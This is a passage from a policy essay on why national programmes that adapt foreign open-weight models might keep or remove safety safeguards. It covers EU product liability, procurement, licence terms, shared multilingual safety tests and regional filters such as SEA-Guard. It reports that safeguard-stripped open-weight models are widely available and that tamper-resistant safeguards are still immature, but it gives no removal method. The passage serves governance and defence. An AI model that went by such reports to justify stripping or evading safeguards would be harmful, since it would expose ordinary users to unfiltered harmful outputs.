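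Product liability may increase h more than the AI Act does. The EU's revised directive applies to software and AI placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it can also cover older products that are later substantially modified, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then markets it counts as a manufacturer, according to Hacker and Holweg. The directive covers claims for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, while discrimination and defamation fall under national law.

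The law limits this liability in ways that favour many national programmes. heise online's *EU directive* reports an exemption for free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity, which could cover a university's model. A ministry that uses a model only for its own staff probably isn't marketing a product either. A telecom company that sells the same model to consumers faces a much greater risk of liability.

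Hacker and Holweg suggest running the original and modified models side by side to determine who is to blame for a harmful output. If only the modified model regularly produces it, the modifier is responsible. An adopter should therefore keep an untouched copy of its base model, along with its test results, in case it has to defend itself.

Many governments that build on foreign weights are outside the EU, and these rules mostly apply to them only if they offer their models there. Chinese law gives them no clear alternative to copy. Zhang, in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, finds that China's generative AI rules lack a specific way to assign responsibility for fine-tuning by a third party.

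### Whether cheap removal makes dependence irrelevant

The most serious objection to the incentive model is that safeguards are so easy to remove that dependence hardly matters. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face. Hundreds of them came from gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI delayed in 2025 for extra safety tests. Anyone can download one, regardless of what a ministry in Jakarta decides.

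This is largely right about determined criminals, who don't need a national programme to remove the safeguards for them, except perhaps where they need a model that works well in a language other developers have neglected. It is less convincing about the programme itself. If r falls to 0 in the example, the adopter still loses 10 by removing the safeguards when q is 0, exactly as much as it gains. Whether it removes them then depends on the value of support and on the harm and liability it would bear.

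Procurement can add to those costs. The Centre for Future Generations recommends that public buyers prefer products with published safety evaluations over equally capable ones without them. EU governments buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and a national AI company may depend on the state as its main customer. Losing one contract could then cost the company far more than it saved by removing safeguards. But existing public competitions can be much less demanding than the recommendation. South Korea's contest seems to give safety about 2 of its 100 points.

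Domestic law, where it exists, gives an adopter a stronger reason to keep safeguards. A model without them is free to download, but a company that offers it to the public can still be sued or fined. Unlike an anonymous developer on Hugging Face, the company has an address and a budget, and a minister may have to answer for what the model did. Safeguards in open weights are weak protection against hostile users because they are easy to remove, but liability and public contracts can still affect what a national service offers to millions of ordinary users.

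Developers could also try to make safeguards harder to remove. The Centre for Future Generations wants more research into models that resist tampering, though it acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage and may fail against determined attackers. The same methods might also make it harder for adopters to train away political controls they don't want.

### Terms, tests and shared maintenance

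Fixed licence terms protect the copy of a model that an adopter already has, but they can also remove a reason to keep its safeguards. NVIDIA's 2024 and 2025 licences let the company change the terms at any time to comply with the law, and users had to accept the changes or stop using the model. The 2026 licence ended that uncertainty but also dropped the guardrail condition. A developer could instead make the licence irrevocable except when a user deliberately removes a safeguard without replacing it, and give the user time to correct the problem. This would mainly influence cautious public institutions.

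If a developer promised a year's notice before it stopped publishing weights or providing help, an adopter could keep the safeguards without fearing a sudden loss of support. AI Singapore's last two releases came about four months apart, so an experienced team could probably switch base models within a year. However, a company can't promise notice on its government's behalf, and the US government gave foreign users of Claude Fable 5 no notice.

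A government could make its own promise of access and ask for safety commitments in return. In the model, this would raise p and lower q. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, removal would cost

2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 + 4 = 22.2

or more than twice what the adopter gains. Stanford FSI's memo considers this kind of bargain but doubts that many countries would trust American assurances. It seems most workable for countries such as India or Brazil, which have data or energy that the United States wants. Smaller states might get better terms by buying together, although Washington could try to split the group with separate deals.

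Shared safety tests let an adopter check a model's safeguards without relying on anyone's promise. Hawkins and colleagues have published their harmful requests in nine languages, and an adopter can run such tests on the original model and again after each round of training. For the small training recipes in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a full audit took between minutes and hours of computing. Writing good tests in a new language takes the most work, which countries that share a language can divide.

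Local tests can also show whether a replacement safeguard works. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) includes harmful and harmless prompts that people wrote in Southeast Asian languages about local subjects. On a 100-point measure that penalises both missed threats and false alarms, Microsoft's commercial filter scored 28 and Google's scored 52. SEA-LION's Gemma version and the original Gemma 3 of the same size both scored 92 when used as filters. A ministry that replaced its model's safeguards with either commercial filter could therefore filter less accurately than if it had used an ordinary open model. Microsoft's filter raised almost no false alarms, so a stricter setting would probably help.

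Joint maintenance works better for filters than for retrained models, which are hard to merge. Two countries can put the same filter in front of different models. *SEA-Guard* (2026), the regional filter from the SEA-LION programme, already covers eight languages. A shared team could update the filter to catch newly discovered attacks and keep it working when member countries change base models. Its work would also replace some of the safety fixes that members now expect from foreign developers. SEA-Guard doesn't yet cover Khmer or Lao, partly because nobody has built suitable safety tests for them, so Cambodia and Laos would need to build those tests first.
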